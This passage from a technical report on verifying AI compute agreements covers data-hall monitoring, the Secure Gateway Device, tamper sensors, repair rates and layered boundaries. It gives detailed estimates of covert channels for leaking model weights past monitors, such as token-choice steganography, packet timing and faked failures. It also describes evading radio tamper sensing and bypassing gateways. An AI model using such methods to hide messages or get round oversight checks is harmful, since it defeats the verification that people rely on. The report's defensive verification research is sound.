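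**Monitoring taps.** Co-packaged optics also take these access points away from the Verifier. A monitoring device can fit between a switch and a pluggable transceiver and copy the electrical signal. With co-packaged optics, the Verifier would have to monitor inside the switch or tap the fibre, which leaves less light for the receiver. Monitoring is easier for now at the other end of the cable, because the network cards in a Vera Rubin rack still have sockets for pluggable modules. Taps at the edge of the building can also remain outside the switches.

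A technician can replace a pluggable transceiver without opening the switch, but if the optics inside a package fail, the operator may have to replace a much larger part. NVIDIA's external lasers and detachable fibre connectors keep some parts replaceable. NVIDIA claims that the average time between failures is ten times longer, according to World Journal's *Nvidia乙太網路交換器量產 開啟AI矽光時代*. If this proves true, a sealed switch would need far fewer repairs, although each one might require a whole new switch with new keys. *CPO nears mass production* (Tu, 2026) lists ease of repair, precise alignment and manufacturing yield among the problems that could hold back large-scale use of co-packaged optics.

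Co-packaged optics (CPO) are in commercial use but still uncommon. In June 2026, NVIDIA said it had begun supplying its new CPO switches to selected partners, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, TSMC start shipping next-gen CPO switches for AI data centers*. By August it had announced full production, with CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle as the first customers. Broadcom was shipping a competing switch in small quantities, and Meta had tested it in deployment.

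The research firm TrendForce expects volumes of co-packaged optics (CPO) switches to grow in 2027 and 2028, according to UDN's *CPO交換器正式跨入量產 輝達、博通小量出貨但三大瓶頸浮現*. The firm sees three bottlenecks: the yield of the optical components, the capacity to make silicon photonics, and competition with AI chips for advanced packaging. ServerNews' *Foxconn наладит массовое производство CPO-коммутаторов в III квартале 2026 года* (2026) cites an industry forecast that about 23,000 CPO switches will be sold in 2026 and more than 200,000 in 2030. Verifiers will probably have to deal with pluggable transceivers for years.

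The NVIDIA and Broadcom products are for the scale-out network. Putting optics in the accelerator's package would affect tamper boundaries more, because copper cables limit most scale-up networks to a rack or two. Copper is also becoming harder to use as speeds rise. Hardwareluxx attributes the cut in Rubin's NVLink bandwidth mainly to difficulty keeping the electrical signal clean, though this explanation comes from analysts, not NVIDIA.

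In October 2026, the photonics company Lightmatter presented an accelerator tray and a switch tray with co-packaged optics for scale-up networks, according to Photonics Online's *Lightmatter Delivers Open Rack CPO Switch And XPU Scale-Up Server* (2026). This company announcement does not show that data centers will adopt the design, but if they do, accelerators in different racks could communicate as quickly as those in the same rack. Traffic would no longer drop sharply at the edge of a Vera Rubin rack, and scale-up links would cross any casing around the rack. A designer who relies on enclosing the cables might then need to enclose the whole hall, but encrypting the data at each package would avoid having to move the boundary.

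## Can a whole data hall be sealed and watched?

A boundary around the whole hall encloses every cable between racks and lets technicians repair a machine without crossing the boundary. It also works with existing accelerators. But a hall is too large and busy for a tamper-sensing casing, so the Verifier has to know what is inside, monitor it for changes, and record the data that enters and leaves.

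### Checking the inventory

The Prover starts by declaring every machine in the hall, with its serial number, position and connections. Inspectors then compare the declaration with the building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, expects this to take a lot of work at first. Afterwards, inspectors would return only for repairs and upgrades, for random checks, or when the Verifier asks to examine something. Frequent full inspections would be infeasible because the world already has millions of AI chips.

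The Prover gives away little by admitting inspectors. Someone walking through a data center can see its layout, machines and cables, which are what an inspector needs to check, but not the models or data. The Oxford report advises states to keep military equipment out of these buildings, since an inspector might learn something from it.

Serial numbers alone are weak evidence. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspectors, looking for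 altered stickers, and testing whether the equipment works. A stronger check is to turn on an accelerator and request an attestation.

### Monitoring between visits

A hall needs only a few entrances, so the Verifier can check everything that goes through them. Arms-control specialists call this portal monitoring. Inside, cameras can show whether anyone opens a rack or brings in a new machine.

The cameras also need protection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, which are not commercially available. For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that hold a cryptographic identity in their hardware, each placed within view of another. An owner might still try to replace the live video with an AI-generated one. To check for this, the Verifier could ask staff to do something unexpected on camera, such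 as holding up a code. It could also use laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors already combine with cameras, so that an owner would have to fake the scans as well as the video.

The Oxford report also suggests microphones, radar and accelerometers, which could detect tampering without revealing what the chips are computing. The Prover still has to check what else each sensor can pick up. Under some conditions, power readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data even from a machine using confidential computing. According to the report, aggregated readings are much safer.

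Repairs within the hall need supervision, as they do in a sealed rack. The Oxford report leaves open how much a data center would slow down if an inspector had to be present for every repair. The slowdown would depend partly on how often hardware fails.

One advantage of the hall is that its operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as the last resort if monitoring leaves too much doubt. According to the paper, inspectors, cameras, measurements and the option of a shutdown should be enough to prevent violations in a monitored facility, but this is a judgement, not a test result. Of the eight proposals the paper compares, seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

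*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though labour-intensive. It also cites an auditing framework whose highest level aims to detect active deception through short-notice inspections, destructive tests and continuous monitoring. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

### Four kinds of digital perimeter

Cameras and inspectors can account for the machines, but someone could still send a model out of the building through a cable. The Oxford report therefore proposes a digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without the Verifier noticing, and describes four kinds. The difficulties in the table are partly inferences from the report's account.

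| Perimeter | How data crosses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Air gap | Couriers bring encrypted files and deliver the keys separately | The hall cannot serve online users and is hard to monitor remotely |
| Network verification | Network hardware logs all traffic for the Prover and sends hashes of it to the Verifier | Ordinary-looking traffic can contain hidden messages |
| Cryptographic boundary | A gateway encrypts all output with keys from both parties | Nobody can read the output until both parties agree |
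| Network verification with a cryptographic boundary | The hall records and encrypts all traffic | Output is still unreadable without both parties' consent |

Cameras and sensors complicate the air gap, which sounds like the simplest option, because they have to send their readings somewhere. If they are also cut off from the outside, the Verifier needs another way to find out whether someone has tampered with them.

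A cryptographic boundary suits training. The finished model leaves the hall encrypted so that neither the Prover nor the Verifier can read it alone. Once the model passes the agreed checks, the Verifier gives its key to the Prover, who decrypts its own copy, so the Verifier never obtains the model. This would not work for a chatbot, because its users need readable replies immediately.

All four perimeters assume that nothing else in the hall can communicate with the outside and that nobody can smuggle in a device that does. Even then, the Oxford report warns that a digital perimeter is not enough on its own. A Verifier who can inspect every message may still not know what it means, because the Prover could hide information in the last digits of timestamps or other numbers, which normally look like noise.

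The report therefore proposes checking the computations as well as the traffic. The Prover's hall would produce hashes of its work. The Prover would later take the original data to a second data center on neutral territory, whose hardware both parties had examined. Software there would confirm that the data matched the hashes, test it against the rules, report the result and delete the data. The Prover could also record traffic at smaller gateways nested inside the hall.

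### How the Secure Gateway Device works

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, develops network verification into a detailed design. Its Secure Gateway Device is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving the cluster, but it does not prevent the work itself.

In the main version, the device is between the point where the hall decrypts incoming traffic and the network that leads to the servers. A large hall would probably need many such devices, because every outside link has to pass through one. A chatbot's reply would leave the hall as follows:

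1. Before any traffic arrives, the Prover's and Verifier's machines each commit to a random number. They then reveal the numbers and combine them, so that neither party can choose the result.
2. The reply leaves the servers as packets, each with a header containing delivery information.
3. A component called the Active Warden cleans the headers. It replaces the values that the sender could have chosen freely with the shared random numbers, and sets any padding to zero. It keeps a record of these changes so that later packets still reach the right place.
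4. The Warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
5. A hash processor computes a hash of the packets' contents, usually for a group of packets at once, and sends only the hashes to the Verifier.
6. The Prover stores the original data. The Verifier can later pick any hash and ask the Prover to submit the matching prompts and replies to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that it produces the same hash.

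The headers need cleaning because small choices in them can carry information. When a server opens a connection, for example, it typically picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities. A dishonest operator could use that choice to send nearly 15 bits with each connection.

The Verifier can check a random sample of the hashes, just as it can take apart a random sample of chips. With 3,200 challenges, it has a 96% chance of catching a Prover who falsifies one record in a thousand, provided that the secure facility recognises every false record it examines.

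### Why neither side has to trust the other's processor

The design relies on passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal. A splitter has no processor or software. Optical isolators let light through in only one direction, which prevents a party monitoring the signal from interfering with it.

The hash processor serves the Verifier, so the Prover may worry that it will send out secrets along with the hashes. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the Prover a copy of everything the processor sends, and the Prover can check this output by recomputing the hashes from its own records. The processor might still leak secrets through small changes in timing, so the hashes also pass through a re-timing device that the Prover controls.

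The Verifier may then worry that this device alters the hashes, so another splitter sends a copy of the device's output back to the hash processor, which checks that nothing has changed. Both parties can also monitor the Warden's output to confirm that it used the right random numbers.

Each party therefore relies on its own processor and on the optical parts. The parties still have to inspect those parts and make sure nobody rearranges the fibres later, but this should be much easier than checking a modern chip for a backdoor.

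The Prover also needs to know that the hashes won't reveal its customers' conversations. If each hash covered a single token, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and find the one that matches. A Verifier running one specialised chip for a month could guess sensible text up to about seven tokens long. The paper suggests sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing a hundred packets together.

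Storing the originals seems affordable. For 100,000 accelerators that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, the paper estimates that the Prover would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. This deliberately high estimate assumes 200 bytes of packaging around every token and no compression.

### What could still leak out

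The largest remaining problem is that a dishonest Prover could hide a message in the model's replies. The same model can produce slightly different results from the same input, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order. The secure facility therefore has to accept small differences when it repeats a computation, so the Prover could choose between acceptable tokens to spell out the message.

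The paper estimates that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per output token, based on an earlier experiment with one language model. For a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, the hidden capacity would be

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second.

This is 5 megabytes per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The estimate is a worst case, in which the whole cluster serves users at full capacity and the attacker controls every output.

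The paper describes several other channels. The capacities below are also its estimates, or follow directly from them.

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of output tokens | 40 million bits per second for the cluster | Make results exactly repeatable, or add noise |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period | Up to 1,900 bits per second on a 100-gigabit link | Fix the number for each connection |
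| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Have the Warden impose a fixed order |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1,000 bits per day for the cluster | Look for suspicious failure rates, or add fake failures |

Repeatable results would be the most valuable improvement. Some software already gives identical results if the hardware, program and grouping of requests stay the same. The Prover would have to log these details so that the secure facility could repeat the work on identical hardware or a simulation of it. According to the paper, DeepSeek has released software for repeatable computation with a large commercial model, supposedly with little loss of speed.

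Alternatively, the Warden could help choose each token. The cluster would send it about 50 candidates with their scores, and the Warden would add just enough noise to hide the rounding differences, then select one. This would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. The noise might affect reply quality, so someone would have to test how much noise the model can tolerate.

Nobody has built or tested the complete device. Other teams have built parts of it, including header-cleaning equipment for 100-gigabit links, but the paper's simulation ran at only about 39 megabits per second. According to the paper, a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, and specialists should try to defeat the device.

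The design also doesn't limit hidden messages going into the hall, so the Prover could send secret instructions disguised as user prompts. It assumes that the hall has no other route out and relies on physical monitoring to ensure this.

### Testing hardware together

Both parties need to examine the monitoring equipment before they install it, but neither wants the other to do so alone. If the Verifier tests a device in its own laboratory, the Prover may suspect that the Verifier has added something. If the Prover then tests it in its own laboratory, the Verifier may suspect the Prover of the same.

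The Oxford report proposes a joint hardware verification facility, where engineers from both parties test equipment at the same time. Both parties would secure the building and control what enters and leaves. The engineers could examine network taps, sensors and complete small data centers before these go into use.

### A data center in a shipping container

Armed forces may refuse to reveal where their AI hardware is, because an enemy could attack it. For them, the Oxford report suggests a containerised data center, a shipping container with one or more groups of accelerators inside. It would work roughly like this:

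1. Both parties examine the hardware in a joint facility, install sensors and seal the container.
2. The Prover moves the container wherever it likes.
3. The container sends regular signed messages to show that nobody has tampered with it. If the agreement requires it, the container also sends hashes of its work for later checking.
4. All messages travel through the Prover's own network, which disguises their origin.
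5. If contact stops for longer than an agreed time, the Prover has to bring the container back for inspection.

The Verifier would know what hardware is in the container and have evidence that it is intact, but would not know where the container is, so the container is unsuitable for rules that depend on location. The Prover would also have to block or disguise the timed challenges described earlier, because they could narrow down the container's location.

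The sensors could give away the containers' locations too. In the report's example, the Verifier causes a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and notes exactly when each container's sensors react. Repeating this from a few places would reveal where the containers are. Shielding and less precise sensors would help, as would processing the readings only in software that the Prover has inspected, but none would be perfect. A container's electricity use might also be a clue to its location.

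Repairs are awkward because nobody may open the container outside the joint facility. The Prover can include spare capacity from the start and leave broken parts in place, or take the container out of service and transport it back to the facility. Returning it often would be expensive and might reveal where it came from.

A state might also refuse to provide hashes of everything its military computers do. The report suggests a narrower agreement in which containers may run only finished models, while all major development happens in large data centers at known locations. It calls the whole proposal highly speculative.

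### How far does the arms-control comparison go?

The best precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that the treaty banned the SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. According to the Oxford report, the United States could check missiles as they left one Soviet facility, using equipment that engineers had started developing years before the treaty was signed. The treaty's inspectors also visited sites much more sensitive than a typical data center. Rival states can therefore agree on detailed monitoring of a building if they have time to design the monitoring.

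Even perfect monitoring of one hall would not reveal another that the Prover never declared. Similarly, Avellar and Grunewald explain that the IAEA's heavy reliance on inspecting individual facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a broader range of information about each country. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. In a separate effort limited to large facilities, Epoch identified the buildings that house 15% of the chips.

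The comparison with missiles is imperfect even at a declared hall. Inspectors can count accelerators much as they counted missiles, but they cannot tell from the count what the accelerators compute. A missile also has to leave through a large door, but a one-terabyte model fits on a memory card smaller than a fingernail.

To prove that no data can escape, the Prover has to show that nothing in the hall can transmit. A radio transmitter can be tiny, and the Oxford report warns that a small drone could carry one in. Shielding the building would block many radio signals, but the Verifier would have to check every opening in the shield.

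A server can send a message over the power lines by varying how much electricity it uses, which someone outside the building might be able to measure. Heat could carry a message in a similar way. These channels are probably too slow to leak a whole model, but the answer to a hidden calculation may be short enough to send. Energy storage like that in a Rubin rack might smooth out some power signals, although its designers did not intend it as a defence.

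The Verifier can search technicians and guards at the entrances, but they can still carry out information in their memory. Employees could also expose a violation, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need little new technology and could start sooner than network taps. It is unclear how well they would work against a state, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

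## How does the size of the boundary change sensing, repair and the value of a breach?

Enlarging the boundary changes how well sensors work, how often someone has to open it, and how many accelerators an intruder can reach. Engineers have tested tamper sensors on single cards and servers, but most of the comparison below comes from arithmetic.

### Surface, crossings and disturbance

A close-fitting casing around a GB200 rack would have a surface of

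2 × (2.24 × 0.6 + 2.24 × 1.07 + 0.6 × 1.07) ≈ 8.8 square metres,

or about 1,220 square centimetres for each of the 72 accelerators.

The other sizes in the table rest on assumptions. A server tray is 4.4 centimetres high and has the same 45-by-76-centimetre footprint as the server that Staat, Tobisch and colleagues fitted with sensors for *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021). Each board takes up a quarter of the tray's floor, and a package casing measures 8 by 8 by 1 centimetres. The hall is 6 metres high and holds 200,000 accelerators, with 5 square metres of floor for each rack.

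| Boundary (accelerators) | Total surface | Surface per accelerator | What crosses it | What disturbs the sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package (1) | 0.016 m² | 160 cm² | NVLink, CPU or PCIe links, power | Heat |
| Board (2) | 0.22 m² | 1,120 cm² | NVLink, PCIe, power, usually coolant | Heat, coolant flow |
| Server tray (4) | 0.79 m² | 1,980 cm² | About 280 NVLink cables, 8 network ports, management lines, power, coolant | Fans, coolant flow, vibration |
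| Rack (72) | 8.8 m² | 1,220 cm² | 144 network ports, management lines, power, coolant, air | Fans, coolant flow, technicians replacing trays |
| Hall (200,000) | 31,000 m² | 1,530 cm² | Outside cables, power, water, air, doors | Staff, deliveries, building machinery |

From board to hall, the boundary's surface area per accelerator varies by no more than a factor of two, so a larger boundary doesn't save much sensing material. But a probe needs the same size of hole in a hall's wall as in a board's casing, and the hall has more than 100,000 times as much surface to search.

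### Which sensors work at which size?

A small casing can be protected by a mesh, a fine conductor that runs back and forth through its walls. Cutting or moving the conductor changes its resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge), which triggers the alarm. Manufacturers already sell plug-in cards protected this way, such as the IBM 4767. According to Staat and colleagues, making such a mesh takes many intricate steps, and nobody can open it and seal it again.

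A mesh can also work without a battery. Petrie and Aarne describe deriving a secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that damage to the mesh destroys the key. Deriving the key may take seconds, but some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the casing might also need active sensors.

Commercial protection for a whole server can be much simpler. Staat and colleagues describe an Amazon key-management appliance with a hard metal case and a switch that erases the appliance's secrets when someone removes the cover. Such a switch might not detect someone drilling into the case.

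**Radio.** Staat and colleagues wanted something more sensitive for a whole server. They put two antennas inside a metal case and measured how radio waves travelled between them. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so inserting an object changes the signal. The system works as follows:

1. While the case is known to be intact, the system records a reference signal.
2. It observes normal operation for a while and discards the frequencies that fluctuate most.
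3. It repeats the measurement continually and calculates how far each result is from the reference.
4. If the difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

In an empty aluminium box, this method detected needles 0.1 millimetres thick inserted to a depth of 16 millimetres. A harder test ran for ten days on a running server with a changing workload. With the threshold set so that no normal measurement caused an alarm, the method detected a 1-millimetre needle, inserted 40 millimetres, at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing less than $5 detected it at 90 to 108 of those positions.

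These results depend on where the needle went in. The server had 170 usable holes, but the long test used only the region the antennas covered well. In the empty box, objects within about a centimetre of the wall were also hard to detect. An attacker would look for these blind spots, and a designer would need more antennas or a different layout to remove them.

Fans also make tampering harder to detect. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) tested a desktop computer measuring 43 by 43 by 20.5 centimetres, using a much narrower band of frequencies. When the threshold was chosen with the fan off, turning the fan on made 83% of normal measurements look like tampering. Raising the threshold removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of needle insertions.

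A small panel of 64 adjustable radio reflectors solved most of this problem. The researchers chose settings that kept the signal as steady as possible while the fan was running. With the threshold unchanged, false alarms fell to 2.4% and missed insertions to 20%. The fanless trays of a Vera Rubin rack might make radio sensing easier, although neither experiment tested liquid cooling.

Radio sensing suits hardware that needs repairs, since the Verifier can record a new reference after each one. Someone trustworthy has to check the contents first, or the new reference could make a hidden device look normal.

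No one seems to have published a test of mesh or radio sensing around a full AI rack. Seals and cameras are the established tools for racks and rooms. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but breaking them unnoticed on a large share of a data center's accelerators would probably be difficult.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, an American research institute concerned with AI risk, proposes an enclosure for a group of eight Blackwell racks, mainly to stop hidden devices from communicating with the outside. Sheet metal covers at least five sides, and cables, coolant and air pass through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Metal pipes and the water inside them can carry electrical signals, so both need grounding, and the power cables need filters. An inspector can check the metal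 by turning on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal leaks out.

The enclosure needs doors for maintenance, so it also relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections. MIRI estimates that the parts for the whole defence would cost less than 1% of what the cluster costs, but this figure comes from a three-week research project, not a prototype. Enclosing each rack separately would leave less hardware able to communicate unmonitored but would cost more.

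### How often would someone need to open it?

If an accelerator and the equipment that supports it fail once every 50,000 hours on average, a group of N accelerators has a failure every

T = 50,000 / N hours.

This rate is a reasonable order of magnitude. Meta's Llama 3 training run had about one interruption per 44,500 accelerator-hours. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training failures, cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes among 100,000 GPUs, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours. Network links alone could cause this many failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that, even if each link lasts five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first link failure in under half an hour.

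Some clusters fail less often. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) quotes a peak of 56.6 hours between failures for 3,000 GPUs, or about one failure per 170,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, all the intervals below would be more than three times as long.

Some failures need no repair. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures during training, reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance. In a separate study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes resolved 73% of failures. The table shows how much this matters.

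| Accelerators inside | Time between failures | If a restart fixes 22.7% | If a restart fixes 73% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years | 7.4 years | 21 years |
| 4 | 521 days | 1.8 years | 5.3 years |
| 8 | 260 days | 337 days | 2.6 years |
| 72 | 29 days | 37 days | 107 days |
| 200,000 | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 56 minutes |

The last two columns may still overstate how often someone has to open the casing, because a hardware reset fixes some of the remaining failures.

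A smaller boundary also contains fewer parts that can fail. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78% of interruptions. HBM faults accounted for 22.9% of all interruptions and faulty GPU compute for 7.4%. With a package boundary, technicians can replace parts outside it, such as drives, without touching the boundary. When the HBM fails, the operator replaces the whole package instead of opening it.

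Some openings also bring in outsiders. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, with many repairs requiring the vendor.

### Can spare capacity replace repairs?

A sealed rack that keeps eight of its 72 accelerators as spares runs out of them at the ninth failure. If each failure disables one accelerator, this happens after an average of

50,000 × (1/72 + 1/71 + … + 1/64) ≈ 6,600 hours,

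or about nine months. If a restart fixes 73% of failures, the spares last about 2.8 years. But if each failure disables a whole tray of four, and restarts fix none of them, the third failure leaves too few accelerators after only about three months.

Leaving the rack sealed for its whole useful life would take many more spares. If nobody repairs anything, the share of accelerators still working after t hours is

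e^(−t / 50,000).

After four years, about 50% of the accelerators still work, or about 83% if restarts fix 73% of failures. The average loss is the same whether the accelerators are in one large enclosure or many small ones, but small enclosures let the operator replace a failed unit while the others stay sealed. The operator of a sealed rack has to buy spares in advance and provide power connections, cooling and space for them.

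Testing the hardware before sealing it could help. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers tackled recurring faults. Machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. A manufacturer could therefore run a rack under heavy load for several weeks, replace anything unreliable, and then seal the casing.

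Technicians in a hall can make repairs without opening the boundary, so the purpose of spares there is to reduce the number of deliveries the Verifier must check. A hall with 200,000 accelerators might have 96 failures a day. If each failure required a new accelerator and each accelerator arrived separately, the Verifier would have to check 96 deliveries a day. A single inspected delivery of 1,000, stored inside the hall, would last about ten days. Broken accelerators could also be kept inside until a supervised collection.

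### What does one breach expose?

The table shows how many enclosures an attacker would have to breach to free 10,000 accelerators from a licensing rule. It also shows the attacker's chance of going unnoticed if the Verifier has an independent chance of detecting each breach.

| Boundary | Breaches needed | Chance of escaping if each breach has a 1% risk | Chance if each has a 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
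| Package | 10,000 | Practically zero | 37% |
| Board of 2 | 5,000 | Practically zero | 61% |
| Server tray of 4 | 2,500 | Practically zero | 78% |
| Rack of 72 | 139 | 25% | 99% |
| Hall | 1 | 99% | 99.99% |

Small boundaries strongly deter a covert adversary, even if the Verifier detects only one breach in a hundred. But each breach of a large boundary is probably more likely to be detected, since someone entering a hall has to get past guards and cameras. Altering 10,000 accelerators inside the hall also takes much longer than entering it, so monitoring has a long time to detect the work.

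An overt adversary cares about cost instead. A simple model of the total is

C = F + (N / k)c + Nm,

where F is the cost of developing the attack, N the number of accelerators wanted, k the number in each enclosure, c the cost of opening one enclosure, and m the cost of altering each accelerator afterwards.

In an invented example, F is $50 million, c is $10,000, and m is zero because the rule depends entirely on the enclosure. Freeing 10,000 accelerators would cost $150 million with package boundaries but about $51 million with rack boundaries. If the attacker finds a way to open each enclosure for $100, the totals fall to $51 million and about $50 million. The package boundary then loses nearly all its advantage, because developing the method accounts for almost the whole cost.

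Dividing the accelerators among 10,000 packages gives no advantage against an attack that needs no physical access, because the attacker can repeat it on every unit. Such an attack could use a stolen licensing key, a firmware flaw that works over the network, or a service password that every enclosure accepts.

Physical methods can also become routine if every enclosure is identical. An attacker who buys the same model can practise on it and measure how an intrusion changes the sensors' readings. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues considered an attacker who uses this knowledge to transmit a radio signal that cancels the effect of a needle. Calculations based on their measurements suggested that this would probably evade detection if the attacker knew how the reflectors were set. The system missed fewer than 10% of insertions at the best frequencies when the settings were secret and random. Making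 each enclosure different in a way the attacker can't measure in advance therefore helps preserve the advantage of small boundaries.

An attacker can break some rules without thousands of accelerators. One tampered package can be enough to leak secrets, and a smaller boundary limits the loss only by limiting what is inside it. A Vera Rubin package has about 288 gigabytes of HBM, so a one-terabyte model needs at least four packages. Opening one package would expose only the part of the model in its memory, while opening a rack could expose all of it. But the keys inside a single package might also unlock data from its neighbours.

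### Can the hardware afford a false alarm?

Petrie and Aarne list rare false alarms among the requirements for governed hardware. How rare they must be depends on what the alarm does. Suppose each enclosure has one false alarm every ten years, and every alarm destroys all the accelerators inside. The operator then loses an average of 10% of its accelerators a year, whatever the size of the enclosure. With package boundaries, the losses are small and steady enough to plan for, while with a hall boundary the operator loses nothing for years and then loses every accelerator in the hall at once.

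Reducing the average loss to 0.1% a year would require no more than one false alarm per enclosure every thousand years. The radio experiments are far from showing this. Staat and colleagues had no false alarms in ten days because they set the threshold after the test to exclude them. At one measurement every 700 milliseconds, the 2.4% false-alarm rate with the adjustable reflectors would produce about 3,000 false alarms a day. Waiting for several abnormal readings in a row could reduce that number, but would also give an attacker more time.

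Larger boundaries probably have more false alarms too, because they contain more moving parts and people open them more often. If technicians open a rack every 29 days and make a mistake with the alarm once in 100 openings, the rack has a false alarm about every eight years. If each false alarm destroyed the rack's contents, the operator would lose about 13% of its accelerators a year, which is not far below the 17.5% that would suffer an ordinary failure.

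A rack or hall therefore needs a response that the Verifier can reverse, such as erasing replaceable keys. In a hall, staff set off motion sensors all day, so guards would normally check the cameras before stopping anything. This may be fast enough to prevent someone from removing a rack, but a guard who arrives five minutes later cannot protect a key that an attacker can copy in seconds.

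## Do several nested boundaries work better than one?

A small boundary limits what an attacker gains from one breach, while a large one can enclose the host CPU, the switches and the cables between them. A designer can get both benefits by putting protected packages in a sealed rack in a guarded hall. An attacker then has to get through all three boundaries unnoticed. This helps less if a single event could defeat several of them at once.

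### A casing inside a casing

Petrie and Aarne suggest putting a larger enclosure around a protected chip. This helps because a focused ion beam machine is far too large to fit inside a server, so an attacker has to take the package to the machine. The enclosure therefore only has to detect someone removing the package, which is much easier than withstanding the ion beam.

The two enclosures also cover different periods. A server or rack casing can close only after the machine is assembled, so until then the package has only its own protection. A Verifier who relies on both layers would therefore want to retest each package just before the outer casing closes.

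The same reasoning applies to the sensors within one casing. If a single circuit triggers the tamper response, an attacker will try to disable that circuit first. Petrie and Aarne suggest a network of sensors, each of which can trigger the response on its own.

### Nested gateways

*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, applies nesting to data. Each pod of accelerators has a gateway that records its traffic, and the hall has another gateway on its outside connections. Each gateway has its own root of trust. A message leaving the hall could be checked like this:

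1. The pod's gateway computes a hash of the message, sends the hash to the Verifier and passes the message on.
2. The hall's gateway does the same.
3. The Verifier compares the two lists of hashes. If a message appears in only one list, a gateway has failed or someone has bypassed it.

To hide the message digitally, an attacker would have to compromise at least two roots of trust, one in each gateway. Traffic between two pods never reaches the hall's gateway, but it passes through both pods' gateways, so it also leaves two records. In a stricter version, the pod and the hall each encrypt outgoing data with keys from both parties, so reading the data requires four keys, two from the Prover and two from the Verifier.

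The Oxford report warns that physical access would drastically weaken this scheme. Someone who can reach the wiring might run a cable around both gateways, and neither would record the traffic on it. Nested gateways still need a physical boundary around them.

The report also proposes separate roots of trust for other monitoring equipment, such as power meters and sound sensors. According to the report, a state might steal one root of trust given enough time, but breaking several without triggering an alarm should be much less feasible. Nobody appears to have tested this on an AI data center.

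Another benefit of layers is that one can reveal a fault in another. An operator who secretly trains a model during the reference recording can cause Kimpson's supply-current detector to miss hidden training later. The Verifier might test the detector by running some training openly, but this would not always expose the problem, because in one case the detector flagged more than 99% of openly run training while missing training hidden alongside inference. A protected count of operations from the package could show that the accelerator did more work during the recording than the operator declared.

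### From 99% to 94%

If layers fail independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each. In the Oxford report's example, attackers get past one mechanism 20% of the time and another 5% of the time, so they get past both in 20% × 5% = 1% of attempts. Similarly, two layers that each detect 90% of attempts together detect 99%.

Now suppose that one shared cause, such as a stolen key, defeats both layers in a fraction c of attempts. In the remaining attempts, the layers miss fractions m₁ and m₂ independently. The overall share of missed attempts is

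c + (1 − c) × m₁ × m₂.

With c at 5% and each layer missing 10%, this comes to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595. The two layers together detect about 94% of attempts instead of 99%. The table extends the calculation to more layers.

| Layers, each detecting 90% | No shared cause | Shared cause in 1% of attempts | Shared cause in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 89.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99% | 98.0% | 94.1% |
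| 3 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.9% |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 99.0% | 95.0% |

If a shared cause defeats every layer in 5% of attempts, a third layer raises detection by less than one percentage point, and no number of layers can raise it above 95%. Reducing the shared cause to 1% of attempts helps much more, raising detection with two layers to 98%. A designer with two reasonable layers should therefore usually spend any additional money on making them more different from each other.

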